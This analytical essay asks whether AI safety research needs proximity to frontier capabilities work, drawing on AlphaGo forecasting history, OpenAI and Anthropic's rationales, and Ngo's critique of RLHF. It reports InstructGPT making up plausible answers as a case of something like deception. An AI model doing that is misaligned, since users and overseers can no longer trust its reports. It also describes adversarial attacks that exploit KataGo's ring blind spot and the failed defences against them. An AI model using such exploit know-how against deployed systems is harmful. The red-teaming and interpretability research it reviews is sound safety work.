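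When DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, Yudkowsky (2017) admitted in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that he "wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and lost money betting against the speed" of its gains. He didn't give the terms of the bet. The essay was part of his long dispute with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to advance through many companies supplying specialised parts. Yudkowsky thought a single project could race ahead. He saw AlphaGo as evidence for his view because in two years Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being so strong that DeepMind was losing interest in the contest.

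He had argued for years that AI could advance very fast, yet he lost money by betting on slower progress. His general belief in fast progress evidently did not enable him to predict when a particular milestone would arrive. His admission is good evidence, because he made it in print within two years and had no obvious reason to invent a lost bet. It did help his case a little, since a result that exceeded even his expectations counted more heavily against Hanson.

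Fuller but conflicting accounts come from a LessWrong discussion more than six years after the match. A commenter called "the gears to ascension" (Gears) recalled that everyone around MIRI had seemed surprised to see AlphaGo in the 2010s instead of the 2020s or 2030s. Gears thought they had paid too much attention to abstract reasoning and so lacked interest in the best brain-inspired algorithms.

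Another participant had talked with Yudkowsky and several colleagues at MIRI's office the week of the news, and would not have called them "blindsided". This person remembered the mood as closer to "here's a bit of What Was Foretold", although nobody had predicted that exact event. When asked what they had seen or heard at the time, Gears answered, "I don't remember". Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, pointed to Yudkowsky's admission and wrote that AlphaGo's arrival "so soon was an important update for Eliezer and a lot of MIRI". He said some things about the program had matched their expectations, but the timing had not.

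The accounts differ less than they first appear to. Nobody in the exchange claimed that MIRI had expected a program to beat professionals by 2015. The witness from the office remembered people who thought they had been warning about this kind of thing all along, but those warnings gave no date, so they can't be judged early or late.

All three accounts are weak evidence, because each person was relying on memory during an argument about whether MIRI understood deep learning. Gears could not name a source, and the witness described only one office in one week. Bensinger's statement deserves the most weight, because it was a concession about his own organisation and agrees with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2017.

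MIRI also kept its distance for a reason that had little to do with forecasting. According to another account from inside the institute, its researchers doubted that anyone could make deep-learning systems safe, so they looked for other kinds of AI that might be easier to control, though they expected the search to fail. The same account concedes that Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to matter much and had thought some other approach would reach milestones such as Go. Better forecasts would have corrected his view of neural networks but would not have settled whether deep learning could be made safe.

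### Whether reading abstracts was enough

Gears thought AlphaGo had been fairly easy to foresee. After a workshop in 2015, Gears had started reading many abstracts of machine-learning papers and guessing from each whether the paper contained a real improvement. Gears recalled being surprised only that AlphaGo came in January 2016 rather than in November of that year. If Gears remembered correctly, this was one of the most accurate forecasts anyone made, and it required only public papers.

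Bensinger doubted that every competent researcher who was paying attention had known, though he allowed that a few people might have. Gears then argued more narrowly that people who kept up with Go research could tell which approach deserved a serious attempt, because neural networks were succeeding at other problems and Facebook's team appeared to be on the same track. They could not tell how much computing power the approach would need. Gears had been surprised mostly that Google paid for it so early.

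The narrower claim, which concerns the method but not the date, is much easier to believe. The move-prediction papers of December 2014 were public, and at least one blogger had used them to sketch a design close to AlphaGo's.

Gears did worse on the next forecast, betting after the Fan Hui news that AlphaGo would win some games against Lee Sedol but lose the match. Gears had read about neural networks constantly and Yudkowsky had not followed them closely, but both lost bets against AlphaGo.

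There are other reasons to discount Gears' success. Gears admitted to being overconfident about the next advances in early 2016, and to having long been the most optimistic person about research "in any deep learning room", so general optimism could explain the success, as it could for the company leaders. Gears had also deliberately kept most predictions off the record, so nobody can count the ones that failed.

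Other people who looked at neural networks in those years got the opposite impression. One longtime LessWrong writer recalled that he and nearly everyone else on the site who had spent time on them got the timing wrong, because the networks were then so unimpressive that success seemed very far off. He too was recalling this long afterwards, but people have less reason to invent a memory of their own mistake.

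Gears proposed an exercise that could test the claim properly. The reader takes abstracts from 2015, avoids the famous papers because they were selected for their success, and predicts which papers live up to their claims. This is too easy with old papers, since a reader today knows which ideas succeeded. A reader could instead use this month's papers and score the predictions in two years. That would show whether reading abstracts helps people predict which research will succeed, and it would count the promising results that led nowhere, which histories of AlphaGo leave out.

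### From surprise to a place at the frontier

OpenAI's founders also argued from past surprises, but they did not cite Go as an example. Their founding statement (OpenAI, 2015) appeared on 11 December 2015, two months after the Fan Hui match and almost seven weeks before the public heard of the match. OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, had worked on AlphaGo and may have known how well the project was going, but nothing in the statement depends on such knowledge.

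OpenAI's founders cited two surprises. People had once hoped that solving chess would reveal how to build human-level intelligence, but the solution was a large search that was of little use for anything else. Researchers had explored deep learning for decades, and then within a few years it was setting records in recognising objects in images, translating text and transcribing speech. The founders concluded that "it's hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach". When it did, they wrote, it would be important to have "a leading research institution" that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests, and they hoped OpenAI would become one.

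The forecasting argument puts safety-minded people at the frontier because they can see further ahead from there. OpenAI's founders reached the same conclusion without claiming that anyone could see far. Their argument works if a leading institution takes years to build and nobody will get enough warning to build one in time. Evidence that insiders forecast badly would therefore undermine the forecasting argument but not OpenAI's.

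The founders did not explain why the institution has to lead. Uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive is a good reason to start preparing early, but people can prepare without being ahead of everyone else. The case for a leading institution also depends on the claim that whoever is ahead when human-level AI arrives will have the most influence over what happens next. That may well be true, but the AlphaGo surprise is not evidence for it.

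In *The OpenAI Mission*, Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI, recalled watching deep learning go from a marginal part of AI to one of the most important scientific advances of recent times. This persuaded him that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, might arrive in his lifetime. He too was reacting to deep learning as a whole and did not mention Go.

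MIRI responded to the same uncertainty by adding a second research programme, on machine-learning systems, in 2016. A commenter in *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that the programme assumed a fairly pessimistic scenario, in which there might be little time left before AGI and the systems might be no better understood than modern deep learning. MIRI could act on that assumption without building frontier systems. The explanation doesn't mention Go either, so it is unclear how much AlphaGo influenced the change.

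### The missing fire alarm

In the same month as the admission about his lost bet, Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a long essay on why people will not recognise that AGI is near. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) promoted it with a warning that people who wait for agreement will act too late. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did nothing. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

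He expected no such signal for AGI, because people could explain away every sign. He took AlphaGo, one of his examples, as evidence that existing techniques were more general than he had thought, but anyone could answer that Go had turned out to be easier than expected, as people had concluded about chess. LessWrong readers had already disagreed in this way about the January 2016 announcement. In *[Link] AlphaGo*, one argued that superhuman Go suggested that "superhuman anything/everything is getting near", while another objected that networks still could not learn from a single example without heavy engineering for each task.

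The essay's most relevant examples are of experts close to a breakthrough. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Nobody was closer to the work than Wright and Fermi, and both misjudged it badly, so moving safety researchers into the leading laboratories would not guarantee them an early warning.

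But the essay also gives a reason to be close to the work. Yudkowsky pointed out that a breakthrough comes when the best-informed people know enough, while most others judge how near it is from average knowledge. Three months before his reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought it was decades away, because he knew everything that had been learned in the project. Other physicists probably still thought a reactor was decades away while his was running. On this view, a person needs to be "looped in" to the leading project to see a breakthrough coming, and even then can rarely make confident predictions more than a year or two ahead.

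People remember these two forecasts because they were so wrong, and the essay does not count the experts who were right. How surprising such errors are also depends on what the forecast meant. One commenter compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before each roll the expected wait is 20 rolls, and that is still the correct answer just before the 1 comes up. If the chance of success stays constant and the forecaster sees even odds of success within *m* years, the chance that it comes within *t* years is

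$$P = 1 - 2^{-t/m}.$$

If Wright's fifty years and Coulom's ten years each meant even odds of success by then, Wright's forecast implied a chance of just under 3% of success within two years, and Coulom's implied a chance of about 9% of a win within 17 months. A sensible forecaster who made many guesses like Coulom's would be wrong by this much about one time in eleven. Fermi's 90% confidence likewise left a one-in-ten chance that he was wrong.

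The die is a good model only when nothing shows how much work remains. Fermi had no way to measure this in 1939. Go researchers could look to programs' results against human players, but those results were misleading in 2015 because the older programs had stopped improving.

Closeness can also bias a forecast. Yudkowsky noticed that AI researchers who called AGI distant often cited how hard their own work was. But companies pay researchers to work at the limit of what is possible, so the work always feels hard, however fast the field advances. He asked on Twitter how long it took before one graduate student could do in a week what had been the best work of the whole neural-network community, and the most common answer was five years. Someone who reads results from a distance may see this progress more easily than someone who spends every night fixing a network that won't train.

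At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that AGI was far off, he had asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no robot would empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other said that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50 to 60% right, and within months a new method scored up to about 70%.

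Yudkowsky thought the silence showed that the panel's confidence about the distant future was not based on any model. It also suggests, as he partly acknowledged, that most of the panelists knew their field well enough not to answer a precise question rashly. Hassabis was in the room, and Yudkowsky joked that everyone knew DeepMind would go and do whatever the panelists named if it was too easy.

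### What outsiders can infer from silence

One commenter on the essay, Sarah, accepted that a secret laboratory might be further ahead than the public literature, but thought Yudkowsky made too little of the fact that no one had seen any sign of it. Her point has a simple form. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance that some project is within a year of a milestone, and thinks that such a project would leave visible signs half the time. If the reader looks and finds none, the chance falls to

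$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.5}{0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.90} \approx 5\%.$$

The reader's estimate would fall to about 1% if nine such projects in ten left signs, but should stay at 10% if none did. How much a person can learn by following the literature therefore depends on how much the laboratories publish.

The laboratories working on Go published a good deal. Google's researchers released the 2014 network, and Hassabis hinted at the result within two weeks of the Fan Hui match. OpenAI said at its founding that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Yudkowsky, by contrast, hoped that the leading AGI project would not publish its theories before proving them. The case for having safety researchers inside laboratories is stronger when laboratories withhold more of their work. Since AlphaGo's main ideas were mostly public, its example probably understates that case.

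### Closeness to which work

Coulom's guess of ten years is the most obvious objection to the claim that people close to the work are better at seeing what is coming. Someone defending the claim could reply that he was close to the older search methods rather than to deep learning.

The reply has some support. Some of the most hopeful commentary after the December 2014 papers came from a blogger and a general technology magazine, neither known for writing strong Go programs. Müller is a harder case, because he had worked with both methods and still treated combining them as an open problem.

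A bigger difficulty is that the reply can explain any result. After a breakthrough, one can always find the method that succeeded and count only the people near it as close to the work. The reply is useful as advice only if it includes a rule for picking the method beforehand.

One possible rule is to follow whatever method has recently been setting records on neighbouring problems. In 2014 that would have pointed to deep learning, for much the same reasons OpenAI's founders gave a year later. But around 2008 it would have pointed just as strongly to Monte Carlo search, which had transformed computer Go in a few years but would soon stop gaining on professionals. The rule identifies promising methods, but not which of them will keep improving. Working closely with the right method doesn't guarantee a correct forecast either. OpenAI Five's builders expected to need a new kind of algorithm,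 then succeeded with the one they had.

If nobody can be sure which method will succeed, it is useful to know about several. People who build frontier systems usually spend years on one approach, while someone who reads the research can follow several at once, though less deeply, and move between them as results come in. The reply about Coulom was meant to defend hands-on work, but it supports reading outside one's own speciality at least as well.

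Yudkowsky later named two builders whose bold predictions about AI had come true. Hassabis thought deep learning would work and that he could use it to conquer Go. Dario Amodei expected that making language models larger would keep improving them, when others thought the gains would run out. Hassabis's prediction about Go was partly a plan, which he then had the money and staff to carry out. Amodei's is better evidence, because deciding to build larger models could not ensure that they would work. But these are only the successes that one observer noticed, and he listed no builders whose bold predictions had failed.

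A further objection is that forecasters could extrapolate trends without access to a laboratory. Yamashita's extrapolation was off by only about a year. After progress stalled, a forecaster needed to know about neural networks to see why the old rate might return, but that information was also in published papers.

### How much closeness forecasting requires

Safety researchers want forecasts so they can prepare for the right systems. A forecast can help them decide how urgently to work, by predicting when a system will arrive, and what to work on, by predicting what kind of system it will be.

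The date of AGI may matter less than it seems. Yudkowsky borrowed Stuart Russell's example that if astronomers learned aliens would land in thirty years, people would start preparing immediately. Anyone who accepts this will begin safety research whether AGI is ten years away or forty. Insiders also tend to get little advance warning. The AlphaGo team knew the result of the Fan Hui match less than four months before the public did, and even counting the months of testing before it, their lead was probably much shorter than a typical research programme. If insiders can see only a year or two ahead, a five-year project has to start before even they can see the result coming.

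The kind of system matters more to a researcher choosing a topic, and for Go it was visible much earlier. By the end of 2014, a careful reader could see that neural networks combined with search were a serious candidate, though not that a value network would work so well. MIRI could have learned that much without employing a Go programmer, and might then have started its machine-learning programme a year or two sooner. That would have been a real but modest gain.

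The forecasting evidence therefore supports following the literature closely, including on methods that one doesn't expect to succeed. It gives some support to experimenting with existing systems, because people who trained Go networks in 2015 saw progress that didn't show in the exhibition games. There is little evidence for building frontier systems. Company leaders did best in Todd's scoring of recent forecasts, but there are several explanations for their results besides better knowledge.

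Access to frontier AI systems helps with decisions that take only months, such as whether to test a system before release or warn a government about it. But a person can have that access without building them, as the referee of the Fan Hui match did.

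## The argument that safety work itself needs capable systems, and what that costs

People who want safety research done close to capabilities research have a second argument, which would apply even if researchers knew the date of every milestone in advance. They say that some failures appear only in capable systems, and that researchers can find and fix them only by working with those systems.

Even if that is true, safety researchers might manage with real systems that are well behind the frontier. Or they might need the strongest systems but be able to use ones that others have built. They have to build frontier systems themselves only if neither option is enough.

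### How supporters make the case

OpenAI's founders hoped in 2015 that it would become a leading research institution. Its 2018 Charter made this a requirement, stating that to be effective OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The Charter doesn't name an experiment that only a leading laboratory could run, so the reason may be influence as much as research. It also says that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

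OpenAI (2025) quoted the sentence about the cutting edge in a May letter to California's attorney general defending its planned for-profit conversion. The letter also said that developing safe AGI would take significant funding. An organisation that says it needs frontier systems for safety is also saying it needs a lot of money, so the argument is useful to a company whether or not it is correct.

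Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some of the most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods also need a capable model. In debate, for example, two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges, which is useful only if the models can argue well. A method that works on a small model may also fail on a larger one.

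Anthropic accepted that building large models might speed up a dangerous technology, but thought that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. The company's aim, as described in the forum discussion *Anthropic’s core views on AI safety*, is to "differentially accelerate" safety work, or speed it up more than capabilities. One sympathetic commenter thought nobody knew how to make real progress without trying things out, so people had to find some way to experiment.

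A LessWrong post, *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* (2022), defends capabilities research itself. ("Alignment" is safety research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) The post describes giving up research on AI strategy because every conclusion depended on guesses about what AGI would look like. It argues that deep learning had since given safety researchers something to study. The nonprofit Redwood Research, for instance, was experimenting on language models, which would not have been possible ten years earlier.

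The author's other example was InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. When it lacked the correct answer, it made up a plausible one. This gave safety researchers a simple case of something like deception, and it gave developers a commercial reason to work on the problem too. The author also worried that delaying capabilities research would lead to a sudden rush later, when computers were faster, and leave less time to study the resulting systems.

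The best replies questioned whether capabilities research produces the understanding that safety needs. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, compared it to testing a new engine and finding only that it runs better or worse than expected. He argued that understanding the engine requires measuring the temperature, pressure and friction inside it. The post's author answered that nobody can put sensors in an engine before it exists. Another commenter pointed out that nineteenth-century engineers, who built good engines, had few such sensors but did have a theory, thermodynamics.

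In a further reply, a commenter argued that if capabilities research brings AGI closer without making its arrival more gradual, the effect is like putting every safety researcher to sleep for several years. They lose that working time and gain nothing in return. The commenter thought existing hardware was probably sufficient for AGI, so a shortage of chips would not slow the final stages.

One participant reduced the disagreement to a choice between two timetables. In the first, safety researchers have ten years before AGI but see the method behind it only in the last two. In the second, they have six years and know the method throughout. Suppose a year of research without knowing the method is worth a fraction *a* of a year with it. The ten-year timetable is better if

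$$8a + 2 > 6, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad a > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

People who think early theoretical work is more than half as productive as later experiments should therefore prefer the delay. The post's author, who had found strategy research almost useless without knowing what AGI would look like, should prefer the shorter timetable. Most of the disagreement is about this relative productivity, *a*, which nobody has measured.

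### What researchers have learned from game-playing programs

Game-playing programs allow a small test of the argument, because they have been superhuman for years and researchers have looked for failures and hidden plans in them. We can check what access the researchers needed for each finding.

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu developed by improving on the published AlphaZero method. It plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it.

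Their attacker searched a tree of moves, as AlphaZero does, but it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, where an ordinary search assumes that the opponent will reply well. It could therefore look for positions that KataGo misjudges, even if the attacker's own moves were poor. The researchers had to run KataGo's network on positions of their choosing, but they did not need to examine the numbers inside it.

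The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the stones until it was too late to save them. The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

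Repairing the weakness proved difficult. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two of their own by training new attackers against each:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
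| A different kind of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

The defences helped against attacks the programs had already met, but the new attackers mostly found other versions of the ring trick. Such a problem should be easy to fix in Go, since the rules are simple and a program can practise against as many opponents as its developers can train. These results support the claim that some failures need to be tested for in strong systems. When a weak program loses a big group, the loss can be explained by its general weakness, so only a superhuman program could show that playing better than any human on average doesn't prevent elementary blunders.

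*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) looked for plans inside the program. OpenAI Five had no separate component for choosing long-term goals, so its developers couldn't read its intentions directly. But its running memory, a layer of 4,096 units, changed with every decision. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski trained a second model to predict later events from this memory, such as which enemy buildings the team would attack. They found signs of some goals minutes before the program acted on them, and also examined the predictions in its games against OG.

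A successful prediction doesn't prove that the program had a plan. If its heroes are already gathering near a tower, the memory will record where they are, and the second model can predict what happens next from their positions. To show that a program uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the program behaves differently.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether an open chess program, Leela Chess Zero, plans ahead. They altered the network's internal signals for particular squares and found that changes to the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice of the current move. A simple model could also predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal signals with 92% accuracy, in positions where Leela saw a single best line.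 The researchers worked outside the project that built Leela, and their evidence of planning is stronger than the evidence from OpenAI Five because they changed the network's signals and observed the effect on its moves.

DeepMind's researchers used a related technique on AlphaZero. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues asked whether the program had learned ideas that people use, such as the safety of the king. Stockfish can give each position *s* a score $c(s)$ for many such ideas. If $h(s)$ is the list of signals in one layer of AlphaZero's network, the researchers looked for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make

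$$w^{\top}h(s) + b \approx c(s)$$

across a large set of positions, while keeping most of the weights at zero. If this also works on new positions, the layer contains information about the idea in a simple form. Repeating the test on copies of the network saved during training shows when the information appeared. Many human concepts became readable after some tens of thousands of training steps, in a run of a million. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, worked with the team and assessed how AlphaZero's openings developed.

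In a later study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people did not already have. They chose positions that illustrated these ideas and gave these positions as puzzles to four leading grandmasters, who tried to solve them, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. All four improved, which is encouraging, but four players are too few to show how well the method works, and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

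### How safety research can speed up capabilities

These studies probably did little to advance dangerous capabilities. Language models are different. The main history of what went wrong there is *What just happened?* (2026) by Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. It describes how people concerned about safety helped build the leading language models at those two companies and at Anthropic.

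Much of this history concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Christiano, Irving, Leike and Amodei, who all worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, meant RLHF as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

The method needed models that people could talk to. According to Ngo, this was part of Amodei's case for scaling up OpenAI's early language model, GPT-1, to GPT-2 and then GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving later recalled that when the models didn't follow instructions, the team decided to "just make the language models stronger".

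By 2021 OpenAI also had WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. Some of its developers justified it as safety work, arguing that a model that looks things up might be more honest. A researcher from that period described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

Irving had meanwhile moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model, Gopher, and later led work on Sparrow, a separate model trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant to study how to make one helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo thinks people at these companies often told themselves that somebody else would build such systems anyway. Many of those other builders were also safety researchers making the same argument.

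Researchers disagree about how much RLHF contributed. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a 175-billion-parameter model trained on examples. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that the smaller model had probably learned the tastes of the particular people rating it. Ngo conceded that correcting for this might shrink the advantage considerably, but still found it suspicious that Christiano's retrospective left the result out.

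Ngo's account relies partly on memory and on what former colleagues told him, and he changed some details after others challenged them. He had accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back OpenAI's research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly with size and computation, but he withdrew the accusation after learning that OpenAI had delayed publication by about six months. He also reports that Christiano says he didn't support scaling up GPT-2. The basic sequence of projects is harder to dispute than the motives Ngo attributes to the people involved.

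Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced models, gave the most detailed reply of anyone whose work Ngo criticises. Marks said he would have made most of Christiano's choices. He argued that if researchers had tried debate without first trying RLHF, they would not have known whether any improvement came from the debate or just from the human ratings. He also thought it almost inevitable that making models behave better would make them easier to sell, so the fact that safety work had sped up capabilities was not enough to show that it had done more harm than good.

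Marks wanted a fuller account of the benefits. He argued that current systems do much less damage than they could, and that many of them write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. Ngo agreed that some things had gone better than expected, but thought this was mostly luck. He didn't think anyone could reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. His main complaint was that researchers kept finding convenient reasons to do what they already wanted.

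That charge is also hard to prove. Yudkowsky, who had no job at OpenAI to protect, had praised an early paper on training models to summarise text with human feedback. He was especially pleased that the researchers had measured how the method broke down when pushed too far, which is a finding about safety. When a reader pointed out this praise, Ngo said it moved him somewhat towards thinking the work had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

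One common defence of such work is that it helps safety more than it helps capabilities. This can be made precise by measuring both effects in time. Suppose dangerous systems are *C* months away and the necessary safety research needs *S* more months. The margin is $C - S$. A project that completes *s* months of the necessary research and brings dangerous systems *c* months closer changes the margin by

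$$\Delta = s - c.$$

If a project saves six months of safety research and brings capabilities forward by two months, the margin grows by four months. But *s*, the time saved on safety research, counts only progress on whatever is delaying that research. If the slowest part is a theoretical problem that people have to solve one step at a time, a project that finishes some other part early adds nothing to *s*, however good it is.

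Most researchers can't estimate how much a project will advance alignment or how much it will advance capabilities. *A note about differential technological development*, a forum post, rejects the claim that a project is good because it advances alignment more than capabilities, and says that most such research does more harm than good. One commenter added that because the benefits mostly lie in the future, people can reach whatever conclusion they like and will tend to favour the work they are already doing.

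There is some evidence that progress in safety is hard to separate from progress in capabilities. A researcher who worked on *Safetywashing*, a study of how people measure AI safety, reported in the discussion of Ngo's essay that about half of the safety benchmarks tested were highly correlated with general capabilities. A laboratory could improve its score on such a benchmark by building a more capable model. That model may be safer in some respects, so the benchmark is still useful, but a higher score is weak evidence that safety research caused the improvement.

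Another defence is that faster progress now makes later progress more gradual. If better algorithms arrive while computers are still scarce, developers won't have a huge stock of unused chips (an "overhang") on which to suddenly run them. Ngo objects that safety researchers have found reasons to speed up almost everything that might have slowed progress later. Money, algorithms and public interest can all reinforce one another. He also notes that many of these researchers now take seriously the idea that AI might improve its own software very quickly without more hardware.

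One commenter replied that even this process would go more slowly with fewer chips. Another agreed but thought the fastest growth in AI hardware might now come when AI starts improving itself, which would be the worst possible timing. So the overhang argument could be sound in principle and still have been a poor reason to speed up language models.

### How an employer can affect judgement

Ngo's second concern is that working at a laboratory affects people's judgement, including his own. He writes that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He voted strongly against a forum post because he was afraid of alienating the company. He also accepted Altman's argument that moving quickly would prevent an overhang, and gave it up only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of hardware.

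Someone who worked in DeepMind's communications and policy organisation from 2018 described more direct pressure. The guidance for researchers who were asked about the risk of extinction from AI was to dismiss it as science-fiction alarmism and talk about the benefits instead. It took staff months of internal campaigning to change this. Resistance came mainly from the middle layers of the organisation and weakened as more people who took the risk seriously joined. Working at DeepMind therefore restricted what safety researchers said in public, but insiders were able to loosen the restrictions.

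Other insiders say they kept their independence. A member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalled telling colleagues that the safety case for WebGPT was bad and that the overhang argument was a terrible idea. This is evidence that a person can think clearly inside a laboratory, but WebGPT went ahead anyway, so it isn't evidence that doing so changes much.

Marks described Anthropic's leaders as generally reasonable and responsive to good arguments, adding that if they had tricked him, they would probably trick others too. He now publishes less of his work than he used to. Some of it involves company secrets, and some would help competitors sell better models, so he would have to argue with colleagues to release it. Even if his judgement is unaffected, other safety researchers learn less from his work than if he could publish it freely.

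He also thought that joining a laboratory mainly to gain political influence there was a weak plan, since employees will matter less as AI takes over more of the research. He recommended several outside organisations alongside the laboratories' own safety teams. But he wanted many safety researchers to gain experience with commercial systems, because people who lack it can overlook simple fixes or propose impractical methods.

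Outsiders have incentives too. One reader told Ngo that criticizing the field had probably earned him more status than working at OpenAI had. In early 2023, Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague, which studies interactions among many AI systems and people, discussed several ways to make language models better at long tasks. By contrast, Kulveit said his group received "~zero credit" for leaving these ideas unpublished and working on other things, and that it had trouble raising money and keeping staff. Kulveit also noted that Kokotajlo's later warnings about AI attracted attention partly because he had worked at OpenAI.

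A simpler explanation for the whole history may be that safety researchers misjudged how quickly language models would improve and how much money would follow. Ngo uses "pessimization" for cases in which people bring about the opposite of what they want. Before his 2026 essay, the forum post *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* criticised the idea, arguing that ordinary mistakes explain most such cases in activist movements. Ngo's own lapses show that employment distorted at least one researcher's judgement, but he can't show how much of the field's behaviour such distortion explains.

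### Experimenting without pushing the frontier

Some researchers take a middle position. They think safety researchers should study AI systems closely and experiment on them, but shouldn't try to make the most capable ones better. A researcher can reproduce published results, look for weaknesses in existing models and test proposed fixes. If this work reveals a way to make AI more capable, the researcher can keep it private.

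Critics of this position think people learn most by trying to set records. Beginners have many ideas for improving AI, nearly all of which fail, and they find out why by trying them. If they hold back out of caution, they may go on believing that progress is easy, and so fear that AGI is closer than it is. But reproducing other people's results teaches much the same lesson, since first attempts at that usually fail too.

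The critics also point out that one student who avoids capabilities research will hardly delay AGI. This is true, but one student's contribution to solving the safety problem would also be small, so the two effects have to be compared.

Marks raises the more serious difficulty that safety and capabilities questions overlap, so researchers who avoid the capabilities questions will do worse science. Keeping results secret also slows science down, because nobody else can check them or build on them. It is hard to tell whether secrecy even works. A commenter on Ngo's essay had urged EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning. The method became widespread anyway, and the commenter no longer knows whether the delay mattered.

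The game studies fit the middle position fairly well:

| Finding | Who made it | Access they needed |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's ring weakness | Outside researchers | Running the network on any position, plus computing power to train an attacker |
| Failure of KataGo's defences | Outside researchers, testing the developers' defence and their own | The full program, and enough computing power to retrain it and train a new network |
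| Signs of plans in OpenAI Five | OpenAI staff | The program's internal memory during games |
| Look-ahead in Leela | Outside researchers | The full network, including the ability to alter its internal signals |
| Chess concepts in AlphaZero | DeepMind staff and partners | Internal signals, including those of copies saved during training |

Somebody had to build a strong program before any of these studies could happen, but the researchers mostly just needed access to one. The main exception is the work on defences, for which they had to train strong Go programs of their own, including one with a new kind of network. Even then, a program only had to be good enough for its mistakes to be surprising, not the strongest in the world.

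Not everyone had access to OpenAI Five and AlphaZero, and researchers were able to do those studies because they worked for or with the companies. But DeepMind could have given an outside group the same saved copies of AlphaZero to run the same tests, and Kramnik contributed to the research without having built the program. The case for working inside a laboratory would therefore weaken if laboratories gave outsiders deeper access.

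Safety researchers didn't have to build these systems themselves. Wu developed KataGo to play and analyse Go, and the teams behind AlphaZero and OpenAI Five were trying to extend what AI could do. Building a system also doesn't automatically reveal its faults. KataGo had been public for more than three years before outsiders trained a program to look for its weaknesses.

Evidence from games can't settle the question for frontier language models. One programmer could start KataGo because DeepMind had published its method and a strong Go program had become fairly cheap to train. A frontier language model costs far more to train, and companies keep many details secret. Some problems may appear only in systems with much broader abilities than any Go program, as Anthropic expects. To study those problems, researchers would need access to such systems, and sometimes the ability to change how they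 are trained.

Even if outsiders could make every discovery, it could still matter whether the builders care about safety. One commenter on Ngo's essay argued that the people who build AI will decide how carefully to do it, so careful people should be among them. This argument depends on those people being able to slow a project down or change it, and the KataGo, OpenAI Five and AlphaZero studies provide no evidence on whether they can.
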